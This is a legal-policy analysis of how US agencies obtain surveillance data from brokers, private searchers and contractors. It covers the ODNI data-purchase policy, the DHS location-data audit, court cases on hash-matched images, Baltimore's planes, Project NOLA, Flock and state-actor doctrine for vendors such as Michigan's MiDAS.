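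Before it obtains Sensitive CAI, an agency must establish that it needs the data and has the legal authority to get it. It must also assess the risks to privacy and security, consider whether masking or filtering would be enough, and make a reasonable effort to find out where the data came from. It then decides whether the value of the data probably outweighs the risks the agency can't reduce. Privacy officials and lawyers take part "to the extent appropriate given operational security considerations". The head of the agency then approves the purchase or delegates the decision in writing to someone senior enough. In an emergency, the agency can get the data first and do the analysis promptly afterwards.

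This review is serious, but unlike with a warrant, the buyer approves its own purchase instead of asking a magistrate. It can approve a dataset covering millions of people without suspecting any of them, and its own lawyers decide whether the purchase is legal. The policy leaves open whether *Carpenter* requires a warrant, and it predates *Chatrie* by 18 months.

The policy could have made up for some of this by controlling individual searches of the data. It lists an optional safeguard that comes fairly close to an internal warrant. Staff would have to justify in writing any query meant to return information about a known US person, and get a senior official's approval before running it. Each agency decides whether its existing protections are enough. If they aren't, it must add at least one measure, but it can choose which. It could, for example, limit how many staff have access and leave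 those staff free to search for anyone.

The policy does prohibit some uses outright. Agencies may not use CAI to disadvantage people because of their race, religion, sex or sexual orientation, or take adverse action against someone "based solely on" their exercise of constitutional rights. The word "solely" weakens the second prohibition, because an agency that investigated a protester could usually point to another reason, such as a suspected immigration offence.

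### How the policy treats different forms of supply

The policy covers purchases from a vendor that keeps the data and sells searches of it, because it applies to "access" as well as "collection". An agency has access once it buys a licence to look at records on someone else's system. The agency must also consider whether the vendor could see or reuse its search terms, which might reveal whom it is investigating.

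The policy may work less well when the vendor runs the analysis. The strict rules depend on how much personal information the agency expects to access or collect, not on how much the vendor searches on its behalf. If a company searches the movements of a million phones and sends the agency one name, the agency could argue that it received only a minimal volume of data. A warning that a march may turn violent, with no names attached, might not trigger the strict rules. A cautious agency could still apply them, and it must record whether it obtained raw data or analytics. But the policy leaves more to the agency's judgement when it buys analysis than when it buys the underlying data.

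Agencies can get around the review before purchase in other ways. When one intelligence agency lawfully passes data to another, the second doesn't count as having collected it. The second agency apparently needs to safeguard the data but not repeat the analysis. Agencies may also obtain sensitive data for research and development without following the strict rules, if they notify ODNI first, submit to a review board or something similar, and don't use the data for anything else. This exception could matter for AI because an agency might want many personal records to test a model before deciding whether to deploy it.

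The U.S. Air Force and Space Force have at least put the policy into their own instructions. The Air Force's *Headquarters Air Force Guidance Memorandum Establishing Proper Use of Commercially Available Information* (2025) covers its intelligence missions, and the Space Force issued similar guidance that expires after a year unless a permanent version replaces it.

### What the DHS auditors found

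In October 2020, four senators asked the DHS inspector general, an auditor inside the department with some independence from its management, to investigate CBP's purchases. In September 2023, the inspector general reported on whether CBP, ICE and the Secret Service had followed internal rules for "commercial telemetry data". This is data collected from phone apps and sold commercially, and it may include a phone's past locations.

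The auditors compared the purchases with requirements that already applied and interviewed the staff involved. Under the E-Government Act of 2002 and DHS policy, an agency buying certain privacy-sensitive technology must first have an approved privacy impact assessment, which identifies the risks to people's privacy and how the agency will reduce them. All three agencies had bought the data without one. HSToday reported that the DHS Privacy Office, whose job was to make them comply, had not followed or enforced its own rules.

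The members of Congress who wrote in March 2026 described this as a finding that the agencies "violated federal law through their warrantless purchase and use" of the data. The agencies did violate the law, but this description is misleading about why. They skipped the privacy assessments, and the auditors did not find that they needed warrants. In theory, all three could have complied by completing the assessments and then buying the same data.

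They were also careless with the data. Staff shared accounts and passwords, which made it hard to tell who ran a given search, and supervisors did not review the logs for abuse. ICE alone ran more than 16,000 searches in fiscal years 2019 and 2020, or about 22 a day, according to FedScoop's *ICE says it’s stopped using commercial telemetry data*. CBP had interim rules on how staff should use the data, but ICE and the Secret Service had no rules written specifically for it.

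The auditors identified one clear case of misuse, in which a CBP employee tracked coworkers for no investigative purpose. The employee told the coworkers about it, and an ICE employee reported it in August 2020. It is impossible to know how many other cases there were, because nobody read the logs that might have exposed employees who kept quiet.

### What DHS fixed

The audit made eight recommendations, and the agencies' responses varied. ICE at first said it would keep using the data while it finished its privacy assessment, but later stopped using the data. A Secret Service spokesperson told FedScoop that the inspector general considered the Secret Service's issue resolved.

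CBP let its contracts end in September 2023 but did not publish its assessment until August 2024. It described the whole programme as an evaluation, though the programme lasted nearly five years. Biometric Update's *DHS quietly built pathway to track Americans through advertising data economy* reports that CBP was testing whether it could use phones' advertising IDs to reconstruct people's movements around the country. CBP said it would complete a new assessment before buying such data again, but it kept using the data it already had.

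The assessment also shows that a privacy review can achieve little if the agency relies on what its suppliers tell it. CBP wrote that it got data only from suppliers that had verified that people had consented to the sale of their locations. In January 2025 the FTC finalised an order against Venntel, one of CBP's sources, over selling location data collected without consumers' consent. A reviewer who managed to trace the data back to the apps might have discovered the problem.

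The auditors' broadest recommendation was that DHS create a single department-wide policy on location data. The department expected to finish one by mid-2024, but the official tracker still listed the recommendation as open on 9 September 2026, according to AI Analytics.

### The gap between intelligence and law enforcement

Policy Memorandum 504 does little to constrain ICE or CBP, because neither is part of the intelligence community. ODNI sent the policy to the intelligence branches of DHS, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration, among others. If one of these branches buys data for both intelligence and other work, it has to follow the policy only as far as practicable. A detective or immigration officer elsewhere in the same department may be able to buy the same data under much looser rules.

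The policy also requires a public report every two years. ODNI declassified the first on 15 September 2026 and lists it on its *Commercially Available Information* page. Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, describes it as short, with new statistics on how much sensitive data the agencies buy, some of the ways they use it and part of what they spend. This is an improvement on 2022, when the agencies could not have said how much they held, but totals can't show whether a particular purchase was justified.

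Federal law enforcement agencies publish nothing comparable, even though their purchases probably pose the more immediate risk to people in the United States. ICE, for example, can use what it learns from a phone to find and detain the phone's owner. Sherman wants Congress to require these agencies to publish similar information. One question in the March 2026 letter was whether DHS had used location data to investigate people who protested against ICE or monitored its operations. A public report on the agency's purchases might help answer it.

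Where no court was involved, internal rules mostly gave agencies a record of what they bought and a reason to stop buying when somebody objected. The rules lacked a warrant's two main protections, an independent decision-maker and a reason to suspect the person searched. The record was also incomplete at DHS, where staff shared passwords.

Outside pressure seems to have done more to end purchases than the rules did on their own. CBP and ICE stopped only after years of scrutiny from auditors and Congress. On 18 June 2026, 11 days before the Supreme Court decided *Chatrie*, ATF told members of Congress that it would end its Webloc contract and check its other vendors for data taken from advertising. But an agency that stops voluntarily can usually start again. If the press reports about Webloc are right, ICE resumed buying within about two years, while DHS still had no department-wide policy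 on the data.

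## Surveillance run by private parties for the police

A company or charity can also conduct surveillance itself and tell the police what it found. The Fourth Amendment doesn't limit a private searcher acting on its own initiative, and police who receive the results may generally look at whatever the searcher has already looked at. The Amendment does apply if the police go further than the private searcher did, or if they prompted the search in the first place. Courts developed both limits in cases about desks and parcels, and in the past ten years have had to apply them to software that scans enormous numbers of files.

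### What the police may do with a private search

The private search rule goes back to *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921). In March 1920, private detectives working for an oil company broke into the office of an employee named McDowell, forced open the desk and blew the door off the safe, according to *The Admissibility of Evidence Located in Searches by Private Persons*. Papers from the office that linked McDowell to a mail fraud scheme reached Joseph Burdeau, a federal prosecutor. The Supreme Court let Burdeau use them because no federal official had taken part in the break-in. Justice Louis Brandeis objected in dissent that Burdeau knew the papers were stolen.

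A private search doesn't allow the police to start a new one, however. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Walter v. United States* (1980), a package of films went to the wrong address. The people who opened it saw suggestive drawings and explicit descriptions on the labels and called the FBI. Agents then watched the films without a warrant. The justices couldn't agree on a single opinion, but a majority found the warrantless viewing unlawful. The agents' lawful possession of the boxes didn't give them authority to search the contents.

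In *United States v. Jacobsen*, the Federal Express case, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the agent's second look at the package was lawful because he learned nothing new from it. But the agent also chemically tested a trace of the white powder, which had been under eight layers of wrapping. The employees had not tested it. The Court still allowed the test because it could reveal only whether the powder was cocaine, and nobody has a legitimate privacy interest in hiding cocaine.

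The private search doctrine depends on treating the Fourth Amendment as a protection of privacy. *The Private Search Doctrine After Jones* explains that, under this theory, even an unauthorised private search destroys the owner's reasonable expectation of privacy. The doctrine would be harder to defend if the Amendment protected property, as Justice Gorsuch argued in *Chatrie*, because a burglar who reads someone's papers does not become their owner. No majority of the Court has applied that reasoning to private searches.

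### When a private searcher works for the police

In *Jacobsen*, the U.S. Supreme Court said the Fourth Amendment is "wholly inapplicable" to a private search only if the searcher is not acting as the government's agent. Under the government agent test, courts consider all the circumstances to decide whether the searcher was acting as an agent.

A private party does not become an agent of the police merely by cooperating with them. In *Coolidge v. New Hampshire* (1971), officers investigating a murder questioned a suspect's wife at home, and she fetched his guns and some of his clothes for them. The Court held that she had acted of her own accord.

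In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), by contrast, the Court treated railways' drug and alcohol tests of their crews as government searches, even where federal rules allowed the tests but did not require them. It did so because the government had removed legal obstacles to the tests, made clear that it wanted them and claimed a right to the results. A private party can therefore become the government's agent without being ordered to act. The Court then upheld the tests as reasonable.

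Appeals courts usually ask whether the government knew of the search and encouraged or tolerated it, and whether the searcher meant to help the police or had some other purpose. In *United States v. Walther* (1981), the Ninth Circuit found that an airline employee who opened a suspicious case in the hope of a reward had acted as a government agent. The Drug Enforcement Administration had paid the employee for earlier tips and had not discouraged such searches.

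Courts have mostly held that internet companies are not government agents when they search their users' accounts. In February 2026 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled this way on Google's search for child sexual abuse material in Andreas Rauch-Sharak's account. Google's software had flagged some files in the account, and an employee had viewed them before sending a report, according to the Wisconsin Law Journal's *Fourth Amendment-Private Search Doctrine* (2026). Google had run the scan on its own and had a business reason to keep such material off its service, as the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW holds that ESP was not acting as government agent* (2026) explains.

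Rauch-Sharak pointed out that federal law requires companies to report any such material they find. But the court relied on a disclaimer in the same statute that companies are not required to look for it. If Congress made scanning compulsory, Google's position would be much closer to that of the railways in *Skinner*, and the police might need a warrant for the results. The law therefore makes it easier for the police to use the results by leaving scanning voluntary.

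A surveillance vendor may find it harder than Google to show an independent purpose. Google needs to keep its customers whether or not the police act on its reports. A firm that sells alerts to police departments searches because the police want the results, which makes it look more like the airline employee in *Walther*. The firm could argue that its own purpose is profit, but the employee also wanted money.

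### Files that only a machine has checked

The closest precedents for AI surveillance are cases about files that software matched to known child abuse images and that no employee opened. When a reviewer at Google identifies such an image, software computes its hash, a short string of characters derived from the file's contents. Google stores the hash and compares it with the hashes of files that users upload. If two match, Google may send a report without anyone looking at the new file. The reports go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit clearing house that passes them to the police. Google sent NCMEC 547,875 reports in 2020, according to the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Johnson* (2026).

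*United States v. Ackerman* (2016), a Tenth Circuit opinion by then-Judge Gorsuch, concerned the clearing house, NCMEC. AOL's software had matched one of four attachments to an email, and an NCMEC analyst opened the email and all four attachments. The court held that NCMEC was a governmental entity, or at least a government agent, largely because Congress had given it duties and powers that ordinary private bodies do not have. NCMEC had also searched further than AOL, which had not examined the email or the other three attachments. Restrictions on government can therefore apply to an intermediary that is private in form. Courts later admitted the evidence anyway, on the ground that NCMEC had acted in good faith.

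*Ackerman* left open whether the police need a warrant to open only the file that matched. The Fifth Circuit, in *United States v. Reddick* (2018), and the Sixth, in *United States v. Miller* (2020, unrelated to the bank records case), held that they do not. The Ninth Circuit held in *United States v. Wilson* (2021) that an officer needed a warrant to open four email attachments that neither Google nor NCMEC had opened. The Second Circuit, in *United States v. Maher* (2024), and the Fourth, in *United States v. Lowers* (2026), agreed with *Wilson*. The Eleventh Circuit sided with the Fifth and Sixth in *United States v. Brillhart* (July 2026), leaving six federal appeals courts evenly divided.

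The courts that require a warrant compare a hash to the label on a film box in *Walter*. Like the label, a hash suggests what is inside, but someone still has to open the file to know. The Eleventh Circuit rejected the comparison because software calculates the hash from the ones and zeros that make up the picture. A matching hash shows that the new file is a copy of one an employee has already seen. One guide for judges put the chance of error below one in a billion. An officer who opens the file is then virtually certain to find nothing else of significance, as *Jacobsen* requires.

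Courts also disagree about how much the private party has to know. A report may include only the file, its hash and a code such as "B1", which means the file shows a pubescent minor in an overt sex act. An officer who opens the file learns much more, and the Ninth Circuit thought this mattered. The Eleventh Circuit replied that the question is which files the private party examined, not how closely it examined them.

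The hardest objection is that the Google employee looked at somebody else's copy of the file. Fourth Amendment rights are personal, so a defendant normally can't complain about a search of another person's files. The Fourth Circuit reasoned that, conversely, viewing another person's file can't end the defendant's privacy in an unopened one. The Eleventh Circuit thought the match itself connected the defendant to the earlier viewing, since it shows that the same file is now in the defendant's account. That seems right if the question is only what the police will learn, but it is less convincing if the Amendment also protects the account from being opened, because no private person has opened it.

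### How exact the match has to be

These arguments depend on what the software does, and courts have had different evidence about it. A witness in *Brillhart* testified that changing an image in any way changes its hash. In *Lowers*, Google stated in an affidavit that its system finds "exact or very similar" images, and the record contained no evidence of how often the system made mistakes.

*Johnson* concerned a Google video tool that can flag a file if any part of it matches a known video, even in slightly modified form. The D.C. Circuit knew of no court that had applied the private search rule to an inexact match, and it declined to be the first. The Wisconsin Supreme Court may have come close to doing so six months earlier, in a case about a 16-second video in Michael Gasper's Snapchat account. Snapchat had used PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that can recognise images after minor changes.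 The court held that an investigator could view the video without a warrant because viewing it was virtually certain to reveal nothing significant beyond what Snapchat's search had. Justice Rebecca Frank Dallet disagreed on that point, Courthouse News reported, because Snapchat cannot learn from a match exactly what happens in a video. Gasper asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case, and its docket for *Gasper v. Wisconsin* (2026) lists the petition for the justices' conference on 28 September 2026.

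An AI classifier that flags an image nobody has seen before would be even further from *Jacobsen*, because no employee would have looked at any copy of it. The Eleventh Circuit expressly left open whether a private search must involve a human. Judge Raymond Randolph, concurring in *Johnson*, thought it made no difference that no person had viewed the files, since the police also rely on sniffer dogs. But a sniffer dog, like the chemical test in *Jacobsen*, reveals only whether contraband is present. A general-purpose model that reads someone's files could reveal much more, so the comparison holds only if the vendor limits what the police can learn from the model.

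Randolph would have decided *Johnson* on a simpler ground. He thought users could not reasonably expect privacy in illegal content because Google had told them that it might analyse their files for such material and would report what it found. The Fourth Circuit had rejected much the same argument in *Lowers*. It accepted that Google's warning reduced users' expectation of privacy, but did not accept that the warning left the police free to open their files. If Randolph's view prevailed, companies could remove much of their customers' protection against the police by rewriting their terms of service.

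### What defendants gained

The defendants who won the constitutional argument mostly lost their cases.

| Case | Was a warrant needed to open the unviewed file? | What happened to the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| *Ackerman* (2016) | Yes, for an email with unmatched attachments | Admitted |
| *Reddick* (2018) | No | Admitted |
| *Miller* (2020) | No | Admitted |
| *Wilson* (2021) | Yes | Excluded, and conviction vacated |
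| *Maher* (2024) | Yes | Admitted |
| *Gasper* (January 2026) | No | Not excluded; case sent back for further proceedings |
| *Lowers* (March 2026) | Yes | Admitted |
| *Brillhart* (9 July 2026) | No | Admitted |
| *Johnson* (31 July 2026) | Undecided | Admitted |

Bloomberg Law's *Child-Porn Image-Matching Search Flouts Constitution, Court Says* (2024) reported that the Second Circuit found the search in *Maher* improper but still upheld the refusal to exclude the evidence. In *Lowers*, Google had viewed only 31 of 156 flagged files, and a Virginia detective opened at least three of the rest without a warrant. The search first led police to the wrong suspects, a couple whose ten devices contained nothing illegal. Police found the evidence only after the husband mentioned an adult son, who later consented to a search. The Fourth Circuit thought this chain of events was too long to justify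 excluding the evidence.

In *Johnson*, a detective opened three or four of about 220 files before a prosecutor told him to get a warrant. When he applied for one, the magistrate judge agreed that there was probable cause but refused to sign, saying that no warrant was necessary. The D.C. Circuit held that the detective was entitled to rely on that advice, even if it was wrong.

Requiring a warrant in these cases would not stop many investigations, because a hash match may itself supply probable cause, as the Second Circuit said in a passage quoted by Techdirt's *2nd Circuit Appeals Court Says Gmail Terms Of Service Don’t Negate 4th*. The police would lose some time and have to justify the search to a judge. The requirement would matter more for a less reliable tool, because a judge could ask how often the tool is wrong before anyone opens the file.

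### Baltimore's planes

In 2020 the Baltimore police hired Persistent Surveillance Systems, an Ohio company, to photograph the city from the air. A philanthropy, Arnold Ventures, paid for the six-month trial. The planes covered about 90 per cent of the city for around 12 hours a day, weather permitting, with cameras that photographed about 32 square miles every second. People appeared only as dots, but the company kept the images for 45 days, and its analysts could track a dot to and from the scene of a serious crime. They could then combine the track with street cameras and plate readers to help identify the person.

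Community activists sued, and in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021) the full Fourth Circuit ruled for them by eight votes to seven. The majority relied on *Carpenter* to hold that using the images was a search, because they recorded nearly everyone's movements and the police could go back through them later. Running the programme without warrants therefore violated the Fourth Amendment.

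It made no difference that a company flew the planes and a charity paid for them. The search could not plausibly be called private, because the police had signed the contract, the company worked on police investigations, and its reports went to officers. By the time of the ruling, however, the trial flights had ended in October 2020 and the city had then cancelled the contract, though about a seventh of the images remained for use in cases.

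### Project NOLA's alerts

Project NOLA, which sent face recognition alerts to New Orleans police, is a non-profit founded by the former police officer Bryan Lagarde. It buys its own cameras and places them on bars, hotels and balconies (French, 2025). The network has more than 5,000 cameras, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy backlash*. *Project Dystopia* (Agaro, 2025) reported that more than 200 of them could recognise faces.

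Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana told Michigan Public (2025) that the city's 2022 face recognition ordinance did not allow live face recognition from a third party. Police Superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick suspended the alerts in April 2025, apparently because she thought they probably violated the ordinance. The Washington Post didn't publish its story about the alerts until the following month, so the story can't have prompted her decision, although the newspaper's enquiries might have.

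Kirkpatrick still wanted the alerts and asked the city council to change the law. She cited the attack on Bourbon Street on 1 January 2025 and the escape in May of ten prisoners, one of whom Project NOLA's system later tracked. The council considered an ordinance that would have let either the police or an outside operator run live face recognition, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans to vote on nation’s first real-time facial recognition policing program*. It would have banned using the data for immigration enforcement. Its sponsor withdrew it in August 2025, saying through a campaign spokesperson that it needed more study, as Axios reported in *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025).

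The old ordinance therefore stayed in force, but officers may not have obeyed it. The ACLU reported that emails released under open records laws show officers were still sending photographs to Lagarde in November 2025 so that Project NOLA could find suspects. According to Axios, the New Orleans police had also used face recognition for years before 2022, when the city did not allow it at all.

The emails also weaken any claim that Project NOLA acts independently. Lagarde told Michigan Public that the group passes information to the police once it reaches a certain level of seriousness, which suggests that the group makes its own decisions. But when an officer sends it a photograph and asks where the person is, the officer is requesting a particular search. A court that applied the government agent test to that search would probably treat Project NOLA as working for the police.

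A defendant might still lose under the Fourth Amendment, because the defendant must also show that a search took place. People on Bourbon Street expose their faces to anyone who passes, and a single alert resembles an officer recognising a wanted man. A record of someone's movements across hundreds of cameras would be closer to the tracking done by Baltimore's planes. For most individual alerts, the ordinance was probably a stronger limit than the Constitution, but only if the city was willing to enforce it.

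### Flock's plate readers

Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, sells cameras that photograph passing cars and record their number plates. Its customers include police departments, businesses and homeowners' associations. The company stores the records, and a police department can let other agencies search those from its cameras, including through a nationwide lookup. A state that limits what its police may share therefore has to rely partly on how the company sets up its software.

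Illinois bars its police from sharing licence plate data with other states' agencies for investigations into immigration status or lawful abortions. In May 2025, 404 Media reported that a Texas sheriff's officer had searched more than 83,000 Flock cameras across the country, including some in Illinois, for a woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety, but records the EFF later obtained showed that deputies had opened a death investigation over the foetus. In August, Illinois Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias said an audit had found that Flock had also given US Customs and Border Protection access to Illinois data, in violation of state law. Flock then paused its pilot programmes with federal agencies, and its chief executive conceded that the system had lacked separate permissions for federal users.

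California law allows public agencies to share license plate data only with other public agencies, which the state's attorney general interprets to mean agencies within California. In October 2025, the attorney general sued the city of El Cajon for sharing its Flock data with police in other states. The city is easier to sue than Flock because the rule applies to public agencies.

No court had to decide whether Flock was a state actor in either dispute, because the legislatures had regulated data sharing and the police departments were clearly bound by those laws. But a department could break the law by leaving a setting switched on, and might not notice until somebody read the search logs.

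### Contracts, requests and tips

In Baltimore, a contract with the police was enough to rule out any claim that the search was private. A request can have the same effect without a contract, as sending the photographs to Lagarde probably did. The Fourth Amendment has the least effect when a private group sends unsolicited tips, as Google does. It does not apply to the private scanning, and even the courts most protective of users restrict only what the police do with the files afterwards.

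Project NOLA's automatic alerts fall between information the police request and an unsolicited tip. The police did not need to ask for each alert, but they knew about the system for two years and received its results on an app. *Skinner* and *Walther* suggest that encouragement over such a period can make a private group an agent of the government. Google's defence was that it had its own business to protect. Project NOLA would find it difficult to make the same argument, since its main purpose is to help fight crime.

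The Flock case shows that a contract can settle who is responsible without securing compliance. Flock's customers had contracts and were subject to state law, but other agencies could search the data until someone changed the software. In New Orleans, the limit also depended on officials who wanted the information the law kept from them.

A police department that wants to know who attended a protest would be safest under the Fourth Amendment if it waited for a camera company to send names unprompted. If an officer asks the company to run face recognition on the march, the company probably becomes the department's agent, and the department would then have to argue that identifying the marchers was not a search. It would also have to show that the city's ban on face recognition did not cover face recognition run at its request. The San Francisco police conceded that their city's ban covered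 such requests.

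## When a contractor counts as the state

An agency can pay a contractor to do much more than run a search, such as deciding which benefit claims are fraudulent, or watching a protest movement online and reporting whatever seems important. If an official then stops someone's payments or arrests them, that is plainly government conduct, and the Constitution applies to it. It is less clear whether it also applies to what the contractor did. If it doesn't, people harmed by the contractor can't bring a constitutional claim against the contractor, which may also be free to make choices, such as whom to watch, that an official could not.

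Most of the cases arose under section 1983, a federal statute that lets people sue anyone who violates their constitutional rights while exercising state authority. In *Halleck*, the case about Manhattan's public access channels, the Supreme Court said a private body can be a state actor when, for example, it performs a function that traditionally only government has performed, the government compels it to take a particular action, or it acts jointly with the government. The government agent test for private searchers is closely related to these criteria.

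### A prison doctor, a school and nursing homes

The main case on outsourcing is the U.S. Supreme Court's *West v. Atkins* (1988). Quincy West tore his Achilles tendon in a North Carolina prison. The state sent him to Samuel Atkins, a private doctor it paid about $52,000 a year to run two clinics a week at a prison hospital. West alleged that Atkins put his leg in a series of casts and acknowledged that West needed surgery, but refused to schedule it. The lower courts ruled for Atkins, and the appeals court reasoned that a professional using professional judgement does not act for the state.

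The Supreme Court reversed. The Constitution required the state to provide prisoners with medical care, the state had delegated that duty to Atkins, and its rules barred West from seeing a doctor of his own choice. The doctor's function in the prison system mattered, not the terms of his contract. Otherwise a state could contract out its constitutional duties and leave people with no way to enforce their rights.

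The Court had reached the opposite result in two 1982 cases, finding no state action in either. In *Rendell-Baker v. Kohn*, a private school that got nearly all its income from public contracts had dismissed some of its staff. In *Blum v. Yaretsky*, private nursing homes had decided to transfer patients whose care the government paid for. Public funding and regulation did not make these private decisions the state's, and in *Blum* the doctors and administrators had applied medical standards that the state had not set.

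Dependence on public money therefore can't explain the results, since the school depended on it and Atkins apparently had a private practice as well. The Court looked at who was responsible for the particular decision, and in *West* at whether the contractor had taken over something the Constitution obliged the state to provide. It added in *West* that the decisions challenged in the 1982 cases might have counted as the state's if the school or the nursing homes had been applying a rule for which the state was responsible.

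*AI Systems as State Actors* (Kate Crawford and Schultz, 2019) cites lower courts that extended this reasoning to companies that run prisons, transport prisoners or house children in state care. In each case, the state had confined people who could not choose another provider.

### How Halleck narrowed the public function test

In *Halleck*, the Supreme Court said by five votes to four that "very few" functions meet the public function test, such as running elections or a company town. A function doesn't qualify just because the government performs it now or because it serves the public. The Court listed several that don't qualify, including running nursing homes, providing special education, supplying electricity and administering insurance payments.

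The majority treated *West* as a separate kind of case, in which the government outsources one of its own constitutional obligations. New York City had no obligation to run public access channels, so *West* did not help the film-makers who sued. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the city took on First Amendment duties once it opened a public forum, and that the corporation inherited those duties when it agreed to run the channels.

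This disagreement matters a great deal for surveillance because the Constitution rarely requires an agency to watch anyone but does limit how it may do so. Under the dissent's approach, those limits would pass to a contractor along with the work, but under the majority's approach, a surveillance contractor doesn't become a state actor through *West*, because it has not taken over anything the state had to provide.

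Lower courts have also been reluctant to treat contractors as the state. LSU Law's *Liability of State Contractors* notes that many have held that a firm does not necessarily become a state actor by performing a public function under contract. In *Ciraci v. J.M. Smucker Company*, employees challenged the company's vaccine mandate. Smucker's supplied food to the federal government, and a presidential order required vaccination for staff on certain federal contracts. But a unanimous Sixth Circuit panel held that being a federal contractor did not make the company a state actor, according to Bradley's *Smucker’s Out of a Jam* (2023).

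### A firm that scores benefit claims

In Michigan, a contractor helped the state's unemployment agency judge benefit claims. In about 2012, the agency introduced MiDAS, a system that compared claimants' records with those of employers and other agencies. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motions* (2018) set out the claimants' account of how it worked. If MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant an online questionnaire. It automatically found fraud if the claimant didn't answer within ten days or picked the wrong multiple-choice answer. The agency then demanded the money back, plus a penalty of four times the amount.

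MiDAS made every fraud determination between October 2013 and August 2015. Some people learned they had been accused only when the government seized their tax refunds, because the questionnaires had gone to online accounts they no longer used. The state's auditor reviewed 22,427 of the automated findings and concluded that more than 93 per cent involved no fraud.

Claimants sued the agency's staff and three contractors, including FAST Enterprises, which supplied the MiDAS software, and CSG Government Solutions, which managed the project. FAST argued that it had only supplied software. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions for Reconsideration* (2022) rejected that argument after the parties had exchanged evidence. FAST's employees worked beside state employees, used state email addresses and continually sought state managers' approval.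 FAST had also agreed to develop templates for the questionnaires and fraud notices. CSG's employees shared the state's offices and led teams that included state staff. The judge held that both firms were so entwined with the agency that the claimants could sue them as state actors.

The judge also wrote that there was "no question" that only the state had traditionally administered unemployment benefits. This is the weaker part of the ruling, because he had said earlier that the public function test played no role in the case, and *Halleck* had already listed administering insurance payments among the functions that don't meet that test. A court could distinguish ordinary insurance from a state benefit, but the finding that the firms and the agency worked jointly doesn't depend on the public function test.

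The ruling let the claims go forward but did not hold the firms liable. In 2023 an appeals court ruled for two agency supervisors in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* because, as Chief Judge Sutton (2023) explained, the four remaining claimants had not shown a violation of clearly established law. Contractors may not be able to use that defence. The court did not decide whether the vendors were state actors.

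A firm that only licenses a fraud score from its own offices would have a better defence than FAST, especially if officials review each case. Its defence would also depend partly on who wrote the rules. If the firm applies the agency's own criteria, a claimant can argue that its decisions rest on a rule for which the state is responsible, whereas a firm with its own secret formula can claim the kind of independent judgement that protected the nursing homes. Vendors may therefore have a reason to keep agencies out of model design, even though good oversight requires agencies to take part.

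*West* might still apply to part of the firm's work. A state doesn't have to offer unemployment benefits, but once people are entitled to them, due process generally requires notice and a chance to respond before the state takes them away. A vendor that writes the notices and handles the responses performs that constitutional duty for the state. The comparison to the prison doctor therefore seems stronger for this vendor than for one that supplies only a number.

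### A firm that watches social media

The case against a firm that monitors social media for the police is harder to make. Journalists, advertisers and campaigners read public posts too, so monitoring those posts is not a function that only government has performed. A protester suing the firm would have to show that the police compelled its choices or acted jointly with it.

If the police give the firm a list of the march's organisers and ask for daily reports on them, the police have chosen the targets, and a court would have good reason to attribute the monitoring to the police. The case for attribution would be stronger if the firm's analysts worked in the police department under an officer's supervision, as CSG's staff did in Michigan's unemployment agency. But if the firm decides whom to cover and sells the same bulletin about possible unrest to banks, shopping centres and the police,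 it is probably a private actor. That could be true even if the police are its largest customer, because the school in *Rendell-Baker* was held to be a private actor although it depended almost entirely on public contracts.

The protester must also show that somebody violated their rights. Reading public posts is not usually a search, so the best complaint might be that the police singled people out for their political views. That is much easier to argue if an officer picked the names. If the firm's software picked them, perhaps by flagging hostility to the police, the department can say that it merely subscribed to a bulletin. It would then get a list of its critics that it might not have been able to compile lawfully itself.

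### Is buying the same as inducing?

An agency can violate the Constitution through a private party even if that party is not a state actor. In *Norwood v. Harrison* (1973), Mississippi lent free textbooks to pupils at private schools, including schools that discriminated by race. The Supreme Court held that a state may not induce, encourage or promote private conduct that the Constitution forbids the state to engage in itself. Mississippi's aid to the discriminatory schools therefore violated the Constitution, even though the schools remained private.

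The Court has applied a similar rule to censorship. Officials may try to persuade a company, but they may not coerce it into suppressing or punishing speech on the government's behalf. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers then visited to ask what the distributors had done about the listed titles. The commission had no power to ban a book, but the Court found that it had set up a system of informal censorship. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that New York's financial regulator had offered to be lenient about an insurer's unrelated violations if the insurer stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court unanimously allowed the claim to proceed.

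*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) shows how hard it can be to bring such a claim. Two states and five social media users sued federal officials who had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Court ruled 6–3 that the plaintiffs had no standing to seek an order against the officials, so it did not decide whether the officials had violated the First Amendment. The platforms had their own reasons for moderating posts and had often acted before the officials contacted them, so the plaintiffs could not show that government pressure had probably caused the restrictions on their posts and would do so again.

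A data broker also collects phone locations for its own reasons, mostly to sell them to advertisers and other businesses. It would probably continue if every police department cancelled its subscription. Someone who claims that an agency induced the collection would have to show that the agency's money made a difference, and might not know whether their phone was in the data. *Vullo* is not much help to them, because an ordinary purchase involves no threat.

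*Norwood* is more useful to critics of these purchases, since Mississippi threatened nobody and the schools would presumably have discriminated without the books. But the case concerned race discrimination, which the state could not practice at all, whereas police may track a phone if they get a warrant. Also, if every payment for information counted as inducement, police might have trouble paying informants.

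Buying existing records is therefore a weak case of inducement. The inducement argument is stronger if an agency commissions new collection, such as cameras around a particular mosque, or promises enough income to make a product viable, because the agency then causes the surveillance as well as benefiting from it. For existing records, the stronger objection, especially after *Chatrie*, is that the purchase itself is a search.

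### Decisions that officials have to make

Federal purchasing rules also limit how much of a decision an agency can hand over to a contractor. An inherently governmental function is work so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees must do it. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook, kept this limit in its major 2025 rewrite. The current text in *FAR Overhaul* requires agency heads to ensure that contractors do not perform such functions and that officials keep effective control over contractors' work.

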